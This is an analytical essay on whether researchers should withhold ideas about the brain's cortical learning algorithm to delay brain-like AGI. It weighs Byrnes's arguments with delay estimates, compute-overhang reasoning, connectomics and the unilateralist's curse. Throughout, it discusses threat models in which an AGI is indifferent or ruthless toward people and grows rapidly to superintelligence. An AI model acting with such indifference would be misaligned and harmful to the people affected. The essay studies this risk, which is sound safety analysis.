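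Byrnes's human evidence is suggestive but imperfect. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, and he adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a well-known patient without an amygdala all have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely. But none of these people lacks social drives altogether. Byrnes notes that sociopaths find it more interesting to manipulate people than toys. The examples show that intelligence can survive large changes in the social drives, but not what would happen to a human mind that never had any.

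Byrnes expects researchers to take the shortest route to capable systems, because these bring publications, jobs, promotions and grants, and nobody has to understand compassion to build one. He thinks they will combine a learning algorithm with the few drives it needs to work, add whatever reward gets the task done, and start studying altruism only once their machines are running. By then they may have little time, and the circuits behind altruism may turn out to be very messy.

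His one present-day example is a plan that the AI researcher Yann LeCun published in 2022 for machines that would learn a model of the world and use it to choose their actions. Byrnes replied that the plan had an unsolved alignment problem, meaning that nobody knew how to give such a machine the goals its designers intended. Byrnes has since said that LeCun never answered and still claims to have a great plan for alignment, and that Byrnes himself is arguably the only person on Earth working on the problem for that design. This is only Byrnes's side of the dispute, but it shows that a builder and a critic can disagree completely about whether the same reward scheme is safe.

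Companies have trained language models to be fairly helpful and polite without any theory of compassion, by adjusting rewards and examples through trial and error. A skeptic can argue that perhaps they could do the same with a brain-like learner. Byrnes answers that language models learned to behave this way mostly by imitating human writing, which a brain-like learner would not start from. Of his three arguments for expecting future AI to be ruthless, he finds the one about training strongest, but he says it applies only partly to today's language models and even less to older ones. He also says that none of the three is an airtight proof.

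So "will get an AI that is indifferent to people" is too strong if it means a certainty, and is better read as a forecast of what happens if nobody finds a solution. The solution also doesn't have to come from human biology. Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if some drive unlike anything in humans or animals turned out to be very good for safety. This weakens the link between the second premise and the advice to publish on drives, because builders lack a safe reward function, and a theory of human compassion is only one place to look for it.

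### Do drives help someone build the learner?

Curiosity is the obvious example of a drive that improves learning, but the third premise has to account for others too. Songbirds are Marblestone's best example of how much an inborn training signal can teach. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorized version or further from it, and when the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these corrections. The bird's inborn drive to match its tutor teaches it a complicated skill. Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the learning center.

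Signals like these might also explain how a small genome can produce such a capable animal. Patel observed that a programmer can write a reward function in one line of code, so a thousand would take up very little room. If evolution found a thousand good ones, a list of them would be valuable to anyone building a learner.

Marblestone also thought Byrnes would reply that a machine needs far fewer drives to become smart than to have humanlike ethics, so most of what scientists could learn about the Steering Subsystem matters for safety and not for capability. This is probably right about the number of drives, but a few powerful drives could matter more to a builder than hundreds of minor ones.

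Explaining the social drives may not be entirely harmless either. People learn most of what they know from others, partly because they want to please and resemble those they admire. Patel asked whether human intelligence took off because the cortex improved or because new rewards made an existing cortex more useful. Marblestone leaned somewhat toward the second answer. If he is right, the drives that make us care what our elders think also helped make us intelligent. Byrnes can again point to language models in reply, since they absorbed a great deal of human culture without a drive for approval. Builders who can train a machine on a library's worth of text have less need to give it an instinct for learning from elders.

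The other objection is that a theory of a social drive has to be partly a theory of learning. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, everything a person knows ends up in the cortex as an enormous set of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some of these patterns stand for a friend in pain, but the genome cannot specify which ones. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. A theory of compassion therefore has to explain how a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus gets connected to the right learned patterns.

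Byrnes's solution is the Thought Assessors, which Marblestone explained to Patel with the example of a spider. An inborn circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters toward them. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. It takes its inputs from the cortex, including whatever patterns the person has learned for spiders. It strengthens the connections that help it predict the flinch and weakens the rest. Eventually the sentence "there's a spider on your back" is enough to activate the predictor, although evolution built in no response to sentences. Byrnes thinks similar predictors connect shame, friendship and laughter to learned ideas.

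Publishing this theory reveals that the Learning Subsystem contains many such predictors, what each one learns from, and roughly where they are. Marblestone thinks any brain-like AGI would need something similar, so the information has some value to someone building one. But the value looks small, because programs that learn to predict a signal from a set of inputs are very common in machine learning. The theory also assumes that the cortex forms useful patterns but doesn't explain how, which is the part Byrnes wants to keep unknown.

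He avoids going further than he has to. In *Two subsystems* he mentions that the Steering Subsystem may send signals that help set up the learner's architecture, then drops the subject after a paragraph he calls unhelpfully vague, saying it is mostly irrelevant to the series. The third premise would be weakest for signals of that kind. It holds fairly well for compassion, guilt and disgust, but not for every signal from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

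### More time, and more computer chips

Byrnes wants the cortical algorithm to come late because safety researchers have a great deal left to do and would have more time to do it. He also considers that, during a delay, relations between governments and computer security could each improve or deteriorate, and that every year brings some risk of an engineered plague. He doesn't think any of these is a strong reason for or against delay, especially compared with the extra time.

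Some people think that delay makes things worse because of the compute overhang, the stock of computing power that a new algorithm could use as soon as someone invented it. The number of copies of an AGI that the world could run is

copies = available computing power ÷ computing power needed per copy.

Suppose one copy needs 10,000 chips and the world has 10 million. An inventor could then run at most 1,000 copies, and governments would have some time to react while factories made more chips. If the same invention came when the world had a billion chips, there could be 100,000 copies almost at once, and far more companies and countries would own enough chips to run some. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023, saying that an earlier arrival would probably mean a slower and more manageable transition.

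Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it is too late to avoid an overhang: "that horse has long ago left the barn". If one gaming PC can run a human-level AGI, as he thinks likely, each AGI needs very little computing power and the number of possible copies is already enormous. In *Two subsystems* he guesses that existing chips and electricity could support an effective population of hundreds of millions of brain-like AGIs. Waiting ten years for more chips would then change little, so the overhang would be no reason to hurry now, though it would be a reason to wish that someone had invented AGI decades ago.

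The reply depends on the hardware estimate, and Byrnes lists several ways the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that AI researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. Cannell, who defended the view that the brain is a universal learning machine, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because of the memory it would need. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell had two criticisms of a draft of the post. He argued that if human memories can be compressed as far as Byrnes supposes, a machine would need much more computation to use them. He also found it implausible that a language model holds 100 times as much verbal information as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes disagreed with both points but lowered his probabilities a little.

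In June 2024, Byrnes raised his estimate of the most an adult brain can store from about 10 gigabytes to about 100. A reader had reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. A 100-gigabyte memory would not fit in the 16 gigabytes that his post had assumed for the computer, but he kept his headline estimates.

If Cannell is right, Byrnes's reply is weaker but still has some force. Large companies already own far more than 1,000 graphics chips, so for them the overhang exists today. Hobbyists and small laboratories don't own that many, but more of them could afford enough with each year of delay. Delay would then have a real downside to weigh against the value of the extra research.

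On the other hand, if Byrnes is right, low hardware requirements strengthen the case for delay. He thinks people could both train and run a brain-like AGI on very little hardware. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. The forecaster Holden Karnofsky has suggested that the same ratio might be several hundred million for language models. If the ratio for brain-like AGI is nearer to 20, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system from scratch, and that governments could do little to stop them. He also guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* puts the comparable figure for language models in the millions. If there is hardly any time for safety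 work after the discovery, nearly all of it has to happen beforehand, and each extra year is worth more. Both conclusions depend on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which he has only partly explained.

### Language models may get there first

The argument assumes that brain-like AGI will be the dangerous kind. But language models could become superintelligent before anyone understands how the cortex learns, and then withholding ideas about it would have made little difference.

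This objection has become stronger since Byrnes set out his position. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how in 2025 many experts came to doubt that AGI would arrive soon, then in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. As of late 2026, the leveling-off Byrnes expected has not happened, and language models now produce new results in mathematics.

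The objection has a second version, in which language models don't become superintelligent themselves but invent the kind of AI that does. Byrnes replies to the first version that he doesn't believe language models will ever become superintelligent, whatever training and tools people add to them. His test is whether an AI could start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, which is so demanding that a system might become dangerous before it could pass. In reply to the second version, he says he expects language models to be helpful research tools, much like the programming libraries and online archives that researchers already use. He adds that it may not matter who invents the next kind of AI, because the world would face the same dangerous system afterwards. That is a fair answer for someone choosing which safety problem to work on, but how long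 silence could keep an idea from builders depends heavily on whether automated researchers are looking for it too.

Needing a new kind of AI does not guarantee a long wait, either. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how large a change AGI would need, and lists the discoveries that led to current models, from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A change as large as neural networks would probably take a long time to develop, but another like step-by-step reasoning could come within a year or two.

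If language models reach superintelligence by themselves, withholding ideas about the cortex achieves nothing, but it also loses little, because hardly anyone would have used those ideas. Byrnes told Shapira that he did not think he was making things worse for anyone in a world where superintelligence arrives within a couple of years. If language models stop short of superintelligence, the original argument is unaffected.

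The in-between case, in which AGI turns out to be a language model with one or two brain-like parts added, is the most awkward. A good hint about the missing part would be more dangerous than in the original argument, because companies with huge budgets could use it immediately. That supports Byrnes's reluctance to explain what language models lack. But the second premise would be less secure, because such a system might keep some of the decent habits it picked up from human writing. Progress in language models therefore has a mixed effect on the case for silence. It also shortens the period in which silence could matter and makes the sensitive ideas harder to identify from anatomy alone.

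### The argument applied to connectomics

Byrnes's 2023 post on connectomics is the clearest example of applying the ordering argument to a real technology. He concludes that faster progress in brain mapping would improve the chances of a good outcome from AGI.

Byrnes reasons that a map of the cortex would mainly record what one animal has learned, while a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show inborn circuits. He adds that scientists have already written perhaps hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex. They have also mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million synapses, but the cortex's learning algorithm is still unknown. He doubts that more work of this kind would make much difference.

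Researchers have mostly lacked a reason to trace the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem one at a time. Hunger circuits are an exception, because obesity is a major disease and attracts research. A cheap map would reveal the neglected circuits. Byrnes would like it to include the signaling molecules the cells use, since connections alone don't show what a circuit does. He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that our social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

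The claim about the hypothalamus is convincing, though someone would still have to interpret the map and run further experiments, as Byrnes says. The claim about the cortex is more doubtful. Patel put much the same point to Marblestone, asking why a map of all the neurons should reveal the learning algorithm when people who can read every number in a language model still can't say why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that a map would add a huge number of constraints, which could help people choose between theories they already have. Each possible learning rule requires signals to travel along certain routes, and neuroscientists could check whether the wiring allows this. They could also check whether the areas for hearing and vision connect to the front of the brain in the same way.

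Both of them could be right. Nobody could simply read a learning rule off a map of the brain's wiring, because the rule describes change and the map shows a single moment. But the map might still help the field a lot if it eliminated most of the dozens of competing theories. By Byrnes's own account, almost all the researchers who are good at algorithms study the cortex. If so, they are the ones who will start working on a new map of the whole brain. The map could then speed up work on the cortex more than work on drives, even if it contained more information about drives, because so many more people would use the cortex part.

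One way around this is to map selectively. Marblestone wants a complete map of a mouse brain, maps of several other mammals with different social instincts, and for humans only a map of the Steering Subsystem. This fits the ordering argument better than a complete human map would, and it is cheaper. He cites a report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which estimates that mapping the first whole mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a group that his organization supports, is trying to bring that down to the low tens of millions. Even then, mapping a human brain, which is about 1,000 times larger, would cost billions.

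Byrnes also supports connectomics because it could help with whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. An emulated person would at least be a familiar sort of mind. But anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build brain-like AGI, and somebody would probably do that first. He thinks emulation might follow almost immediately if complete maps of human brains already existed when people gained that understanding. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics could be an exception to its criticism, because connectomics does not try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm.

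This argument depends on the maps arriving in time. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that had led the first map of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that this was too hopeful. The engineer thought a whole mouse brain might take roughly a decade and primates a few decades, partly because people still had to proofread the maps by hand. The engineer also expected AGI to arrive well before whole brain emulation. Byrnes answered that he had meant only that such maps were not impossible, and that a new method of labeling each neuron with its own molecular barcode might remove much of the proofreading. Marblestone concedes that maps will make little difference if AGI comes in the next few years. At the end of 2025, he thought it was more likely about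 ten years away, which would leave time to map a mouse brain and perhaps a human hypothalamus if someone paid for the work soon.

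## Whether one writer's silence delays anything

Byrnes wants more time for safety research, but keeping an idea to himself gains time only if other people would be slow to find it. Tens of thousands of people study the brain, and some of them publish theories of the cortex without his hesitation.

### How many people are looking

The Society for Neuroscience (SfN) is the field's largest professional body. It has over 30,000 members in more than 95 countries, according to SfN's *Learn About Membership*. SfN reports that 21,093 people attended its 2025 annual meeting in person or online, down from 22,359 in 2024 and about 25,900 in 2023.

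Neuroscientists write a great deal. Mario Senden's *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* sorts about 461,000 articles published between 1999 and 2023 by topic. Several of the clusters concern particular diseases, senses or methods, but none is built around a theoretical framework. A reviewer of an early version found this surprising and wondered whether the sorting software was responsible. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes the field as "at once thriving and theoretically adrift".

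Public money follows a similar pattern. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the BRAIN Initiative, a US program launched in 2013 that funds new ways of studying the brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists $680 million for fiscal 2023, $402 million for 2024 and $321 million for 2025. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* put the total in the 2026 bill at $429 million. Congress passed that year's spending package in early 2026. SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives the NIH base budget as $47.2 billion, so BRAIN's funding equals about 1% of it.

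A law that supplied $195 million of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget has run out. If Congress only holds the rest steady, the next budget will be about $234 million, roughly a third of the 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million. Congress had not decided by November 2026, when Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted that temporary funding would expire on December 11.

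Hardly any of this money directly funds work on the cortical learning algorithm. The program's large projects build an atlas of cell types, wiring maps, tools for reaching particular cells and methods of measuring behavior. These could still help a theorist, as the debate over connectomics shows. A one-year change of $195 million may well affect brain science more than anything one writer posts or withholds.

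Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on how the cortex learns. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published 31,009 articles combining AI and neuroscience between 2018 and 2023, or about 5,000 a year and 2% of all AI articles. Only 4% had an author from a private company. This category is far too broad to use here, because much of the work applies AI to the study of brain disease. As an illustration, if one in a hundred members of the Society for Neuroscience were trying to work out the cortical algorithm, that would be 300 people, a small number for a science but far more than the two people known to be withholding ideas.

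### Groups that publish their theories

The best-known open effort is Numenta, the company that Jeff Hawkins started in 2005 to understand the brain and apply the results to AI. Its chief technology officer, Subutai Ahmad, explained its theory on a Microsoft podcast, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi, in *Will machines ever be intelligent?*. In the 1960s and 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the cortex consists of similar columns. Ahmad puts their number at roughly 100,000, with perhaps 50,000 neurons in each. (Byrnes's figure of 100 million repeating units refers to much smaller subdivisions.)

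Numenta claims that each column is a complete learning system. It receives a small part of the input, such as one degree of the visual field or a narrow band of sound. It also sends signals to the muscles, builds its own model of the world, and corrects that model when a prediction fails. The columns then vote on what they are sensing. Ahmad contrasted this with a language model, which he said passes everything through its layers in turn and produces each word from a single internal representation. Numenta calls its account the Thousand Brains Theory. The nonprofit Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the company, gives away software based on the theory. In 2025 its researchers reported tests in which the software recognized 77 household objects by moving a sensor over them.

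Academic scientists have campaigned for more of this work. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for a large investment in "NeuroAI", research that applies principles from brains to machines. The 27 signatories included Hawkins, Yann LeCun and Adam Marblestone. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They also listed things engineers could learn from the brain, including how it works out which connections to change when the consequences of an action arrive much later. They thought the brain does this more efficiently than artificial networks. This is a question about the learning algorithm, and they wanted as many people as possible to work on it.

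But the same paper contains a point in favor of silence. Zador and colleagues complained that only a minority of researchers were bringing modern neuroscience into AI, and that the greatest challenge was deciding which details of the brain matter and which an engineer can ignore. A field can have half a million papers and still be short of people who can make that judgment, so an outsider who made it correctly might be supplying something scarce.

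### Multiple discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as famously happened with calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal course of science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. He noted that at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries were also made by other people. Many other cases never become visible, because a scientist who sees a rival's paper drops the project.

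Merton's explanation is that discoveries depend on what is already known, so once the necessary ideas are widely known and enough people are working on the problem, somebody will put them together. A genius, on this view, is someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken several other scientists, so losing one slows many lines of work a little without stopping any.

If this holds for the cortex, withholding an idea can postpone its discovery but not prevent it. The delay can vary widely, even between two ideas in the same researcher's notebooks. Henry Cavendish, who published little of his electrical research, measured the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, about a dozen years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. Cavendish had also found the relation now called Ohm's law by about 1781, more than forty years before Georg Ohm published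 it in 1827.

Merton's argument is also limited because anyone who collects cases of multiple discovery will miss the ideas that nobody found a second time, or that nobody has found yet. Byrnes can hardly rely on this limitation, because he has compared the brain's algorithm to the fast Fourier transform, which people invented repeatedly. If the comparison is good, the algorithm is the kind of thing that others will find.

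### An estimate of the delay

A rough formula for the average delay from withholding one idea is

delay = P(the idea is right) × P(nobody has published it already) × P(builders would notice it) × time saved.

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The last term, the time a builder would save by being given the idea, depends on how the missing pieces fit together.

Suppose AGI needs *k* more ideas, each of which takes 1/λ years to find on average. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, so the chance of finding an idea in the next month doesn't depend on how long people have been looking. If each idea can be found only after the one before it, the whole search takes *k*/λ years on average, and supplying one idea shortens that average by 1/λ years.

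If people can look for all the ideas at once, the search ends when they find the last one. The average time until then is

(1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*).

Supplying one idea removes the final term of the sum, so it saves only 1/(*k*λ). This saves time only if that idea would otherwise have been the last one found. The chance of that is 1 in *k*, and the average wait saved is then 1/λ.

If five ideas are missing and each takes an average of four years to find, finding them one after another takes 20 years on average, and being given one idea shortens that to 16. Searching for all five at once takes about 9.1 years on average, and being given one idea shortens that to about 8.3. The five ideas, the four years and the probabilities below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and are not estimates of anyone's actual ideas.

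| Invented input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is right | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody has published it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Builders would notice it | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Time saved | 0.8 years (parallel) | 4 years (sequence) |
| Average delay | about 3 days | about 1.3 years |

The high figure is more than 150 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of five. People who differ moderately on each input can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether silence is worthwhile.

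An average of three days is also misleading if it suggests that AGI would come three days later. In the low case, the three probabilities multiply to 1%, and the idea has only a 1 in 5 chance of being the last piece found. Withholding it therefore has a 99.8% chance of changing nothing and a 0.2% chance of delaying AGI, by four years on average. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous might accept those odds. Withholding ten unrelated ideas with the same odds would delay AGI by about a month on average.

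The formula leaves out three things. A published idea may be only a hint, which shortens the search without ending it. It may also be wrong but appealing and waste the builders' time, in which case publishing it would delay AGI. And the rate of discovery is unlikely to stay constant, because experiments are getting cheaper. In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost $200,000, and expected that to fall to around $30,000 within five years.

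### Whether a small leak could matter

Byrnes's beliefs put him near the high case. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says the bottleneck to AGI is research by people who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. They don't need a data center, and he thinks it is a waste of time even to discuss regulating them. If he is right, the people most able to use a leaked idea are scattered, little known and used to reading the sort of thing he would have posted.

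The question matters even more because Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. Ten people could do that in three years or less, and he expects it to take between zero and two years. He thinks most of the difficulty comes earlier, because a brain-like learner would not get a head start from imitating people. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, its builders would have solved nearly every problem in making it superhuman.

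He also expects neuroscience to fill the remaining gaps. Once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they will have what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers describing the details. Anyone who got stuck could look up how the brain does it. Those papers are of little use to people building AI now, because nobody knows which details matter.

In the formula, this means *k* is close to 1. If one central insight is missing and everything else is already available, supplying it saves the full 1/λ, whether the search is parallel or sequential. But the argument also limits the case for silence. If the last stretch takes two years at most, an idea that is useful only in that stretch cannot save more than two years. Nearly all the delay must come from withholding ideas that would get a builder to the start of that stretch, during the earlier period when, as Byrnes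 himself says, the approach looks irrelevant and attracts little attention.

Readers of the post disputed the 30 person-years at length. The most detailed critic accepted that intelligence may have a fairly simple core but denied that this makes it quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but reaching them still took many years of research. The critic expected the first brain-like systems to be poor versions of the final one, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the top human experts. Large companies would run these first versions in big data centers, probably combined with language models. Making them more efficient would take time, and somebody else would have automated much of AI research on a far larger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming PC.

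The critic gave about a 3% chance to an extreme scenario in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The critic gave a higher chance, about 10%, to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress occurring before AI could fully automate AI research.

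Byrnes had said that it takes a great deal of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human at Go, and very little more to go far beyond it. The critic estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Byrnes answered that in his analogy, today's language models correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. The critic pointed out that language models would then automate a large share of human work before the new kind arrived, a very different situation from a small team surprising an unprepared world.

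Another reader argued that evolution works by small improvements, each of which has to be useful when it appears. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20, and a machine with some of them should already be somewhat intelligent. Someone replied that this need not hold for people copying the finished product. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that a system with some pieces missing would do only what existing AI can already do, so it would not count as impressive in his sense.

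That reply defends his claim partly by definition, because it allows slow progress for a long time as long as the results stay below the level of language models, and that level keeps rising. Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, and his exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the redesigned "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The critics' picture fits the history of machine learning better, but the steam-engine argument means Byrnes's could still be right. Nobody can test either picture without knowing how many pieces there are.

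The estimate depends heavily on the number of pieces. If there are 20, and people look for them in parallel, supplying one saves 0.2 years instead of 0.8. Even with the high case's generous probabilities, the average delay is then about three weeks, though it remains 1.3 years if the pieces must be found in order. The detailed critic allowed that information hazards might prevent Byrnes from arguing for his view in public. If so, other people cannot check the belief that makes his silence look worthwhile.

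### Whether builders would notice

The opposite worry is that one more theory of the cortex would go unnoticed among the dozens already published. Numenta's history is some evidence for this. Hawkins has promoted its ideas in popular books and interviews for two decades, and the company has published its research throughout. Ahmad told Burger and colleagues that nobody at Numenta had expected the work to take so long. AI developers have been free to use the theory all that time and have not built AGI with it.

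Some people were listening, though. Doug Burger, the Microsoft vice president who hosted the podcast, became interested in Numenta after reading Hawkins's *On Intelligence*. He remembered a passage about a man who levels an uneven step in his basement, stumbles on it the next day, and walks down normally after three or four tries. It made him think about how differently brains and computers learn, and he and Ahmad have since exchanged emails and visits for years. So an idea about the cortex can reach a senior manager at one of the world's largest technology companies through a popular book. Numenta's experience shows that an incomplete or mistaken theory has little effect when it gets there, but it can't show what effect a correct one would have.

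One commentary in The Transmitter argues that citation counts understate neuroscience's influence on AI, because people carry ideas from one field to the other without citing a source. Another points to the growing number of AI papers inspired by the brain.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published in 2025 by the company Sapient Intelligence, is an example of work that did attract attention. It was a small network with two parts that ran at different speeds, an arrangement its designers linked to the brain. It had only 27 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and was trained on about 1,000 examples, yet it did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. News of it spread quickly on social media, and some people took it for the beginning of a new kind of AI.

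Other researchers read the code and tested the claims within weeks. The program had trained on worked examples from the same puzzles it later had to solve, which the rules allowed but which made the result less surprising. The organization behind ARC-AGI then found that the brain-inspired design had contributed little, because an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, did about as well in its place.

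So builders notice a program that comes with a high score, and they can also quickly discover when it is less good than it seemed. A conjecture in a blog post has no score, so readers would have to judge it by argument alone, alongside dozens of rivals that also sound reasonable, and then turn it into a program. For such an idea, 0.2 seems a better guess than 0.7, unless the author is well known for being right about such things or explains what to build.

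When someone posted a warning about such models for readers interested in AI safety, one reader objected that people who expect a design to be far more efficient than language models should not discuss it in public, because doing so shortens the time left before AGI. The writer answered that every link in the post was already public, and that some had been near the top of popular technology sites. This is the second probability in the formula. Repeating what builders have already read does not shorten the time left, but pointing out which of a hundred public ideas is the good one could shorten it a lot, even without adding any new science.

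### Rediscovery with the help of AI

All these estimates assume that people do the searching. In 2025, Byrnes argued that a far better kind of AI could exist without anyone having found it, and compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved the conjecture, despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. Byrnes did not know why, or whether billions of dollars would have helped. He added that a proof might look elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find.

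The comparison makes it plausible that a good idea can go undiscovered for a long time. But how long depends on who is searching and with what tools, and the tools have changed. Language models now produce new results in mathematics, so past delays are a poor guide to future ones.

Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check a proof line by line. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether a theory is true of the brain must run experiments on animals, and AI does not shorten the time a mouse takes to learn. Some steps are getting faster, though. The Transmitter's *The big picture* reports that researchers who use AI agents to write code can specify a model of a brain process in hours instead of months.

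An engineer has an easier task than a neuroscientist, because the engineer only needs an algorithm that learns well, whether or not the cortex uses it, and a computer can test that. Byrnes's low estimate of the hardware needed weakens his argument, because if one gaming PC is enough to train a brain-like AGI, each candidate algorithm takes little computing power to test. A company could have thousands of AI agents invent and test candidates, and this automated search might find the right one sooner. Language models' recent work in mathematics also makes it hard to rely on Byrnes's expectation that they will remain mere tools in this research.

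If AI makes each idea ten times faster to find, publishing one saves a tenth as much time. The high case drops from 1.3 years to about six and a half weeks, and the low case from three days to seven hours. But an AI agent searching the literature for untried ideas may also find an obscure post that no engineer would have opened, and can turn it into a program the same afternoon. If builders were certain to notice every published idea, the high case would rise to about nine weeks and the low case to a day and a half.

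So AI weakens the protection that an idea gets from being one of many, and also shortens how long withholding it could help. Under these invented numbers, the shorter period matters more. Nine weeks might still be useful if AI also sped up safety research, because more research would get done in that time. Byrnes welcomes any help language models can give with safety research. He has little hope of help from brain-like AI itself, since he thinks that any such system good enough to assist with safety could invent superintelligence far more easily.

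### The unilateralist's curse

More than one person may already have the same idea and be wondering whether to publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed this situation in a 2016 paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus, and any of them could publish the details. Each scientist means well and honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, but some estimates will be too favorable by chance. Since one person is enough to release the information, the most optimistic scientist decides for everybody, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is large enough to make them publish when they shouldn't.

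If 50 people hold an idea and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it, the probability that it gets out is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If one of the 50 resolves never to publish, the probability that someone will publish falls by less than half a percentage point, to about 92%. That person's silence changes the outcome only if the other 49 also say nothing, which has about an 8% chance of happening.

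In most of neuroscience, the chance that someone with a good idea will publish it is far higher than 5%. Scientists' careers depend on publishing, and few scientists have considered that a theory of the cortex might be dangerous. If three academics have the same idea and each would publish it with a probability of 80%, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%, whatever more cautious people do. Silence is most likely to delay release when an idea is so unusual that perhaps only two or three people have it, and all of them share the same worry.

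The paper recommends that people in this position give weight to the others' judgment, either by discussing the decision where that is safe or by doing what most of the group would choose. A person tempted to publish should imagine being the only one of the 50 who wants to. If the other 49 have had the idea and kept quiet on purpose, their silence is a reason to think it is more dangerous than it looks. But when nobody knows who else has the idea, the others may be silent because they never thought of it or found it too dull to write up.

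If all 50 adopted a custom of caution that cut each one's chance of publishing from 5% to 1%, the probability of release would fall from 92% to about 39%. Byrnes hoped for this sort of effect in 2022, when he admitted that he could not stop other researchers but hoped to set an example. On these numbers, persuading the others would lower that probability far more than his own silence. It is much harder, though, because he would have to explain the danger to people like Zador and Hawkins, who want the cortex understood as soon as possible.

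## What happened when other researchers held back results

In 1939, when physicists realized that uranium might make a bomb possible, they tried to establish a custom of holding back results. They failed that spring but succeeded in the summer of 1940, with many of the same people involved.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a weapon since 1933, when he thought of the chain reaction. If one particle striking an atom released two, each of those could strike another atom, and so on. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his reaction wouldn't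 work, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time, and they suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

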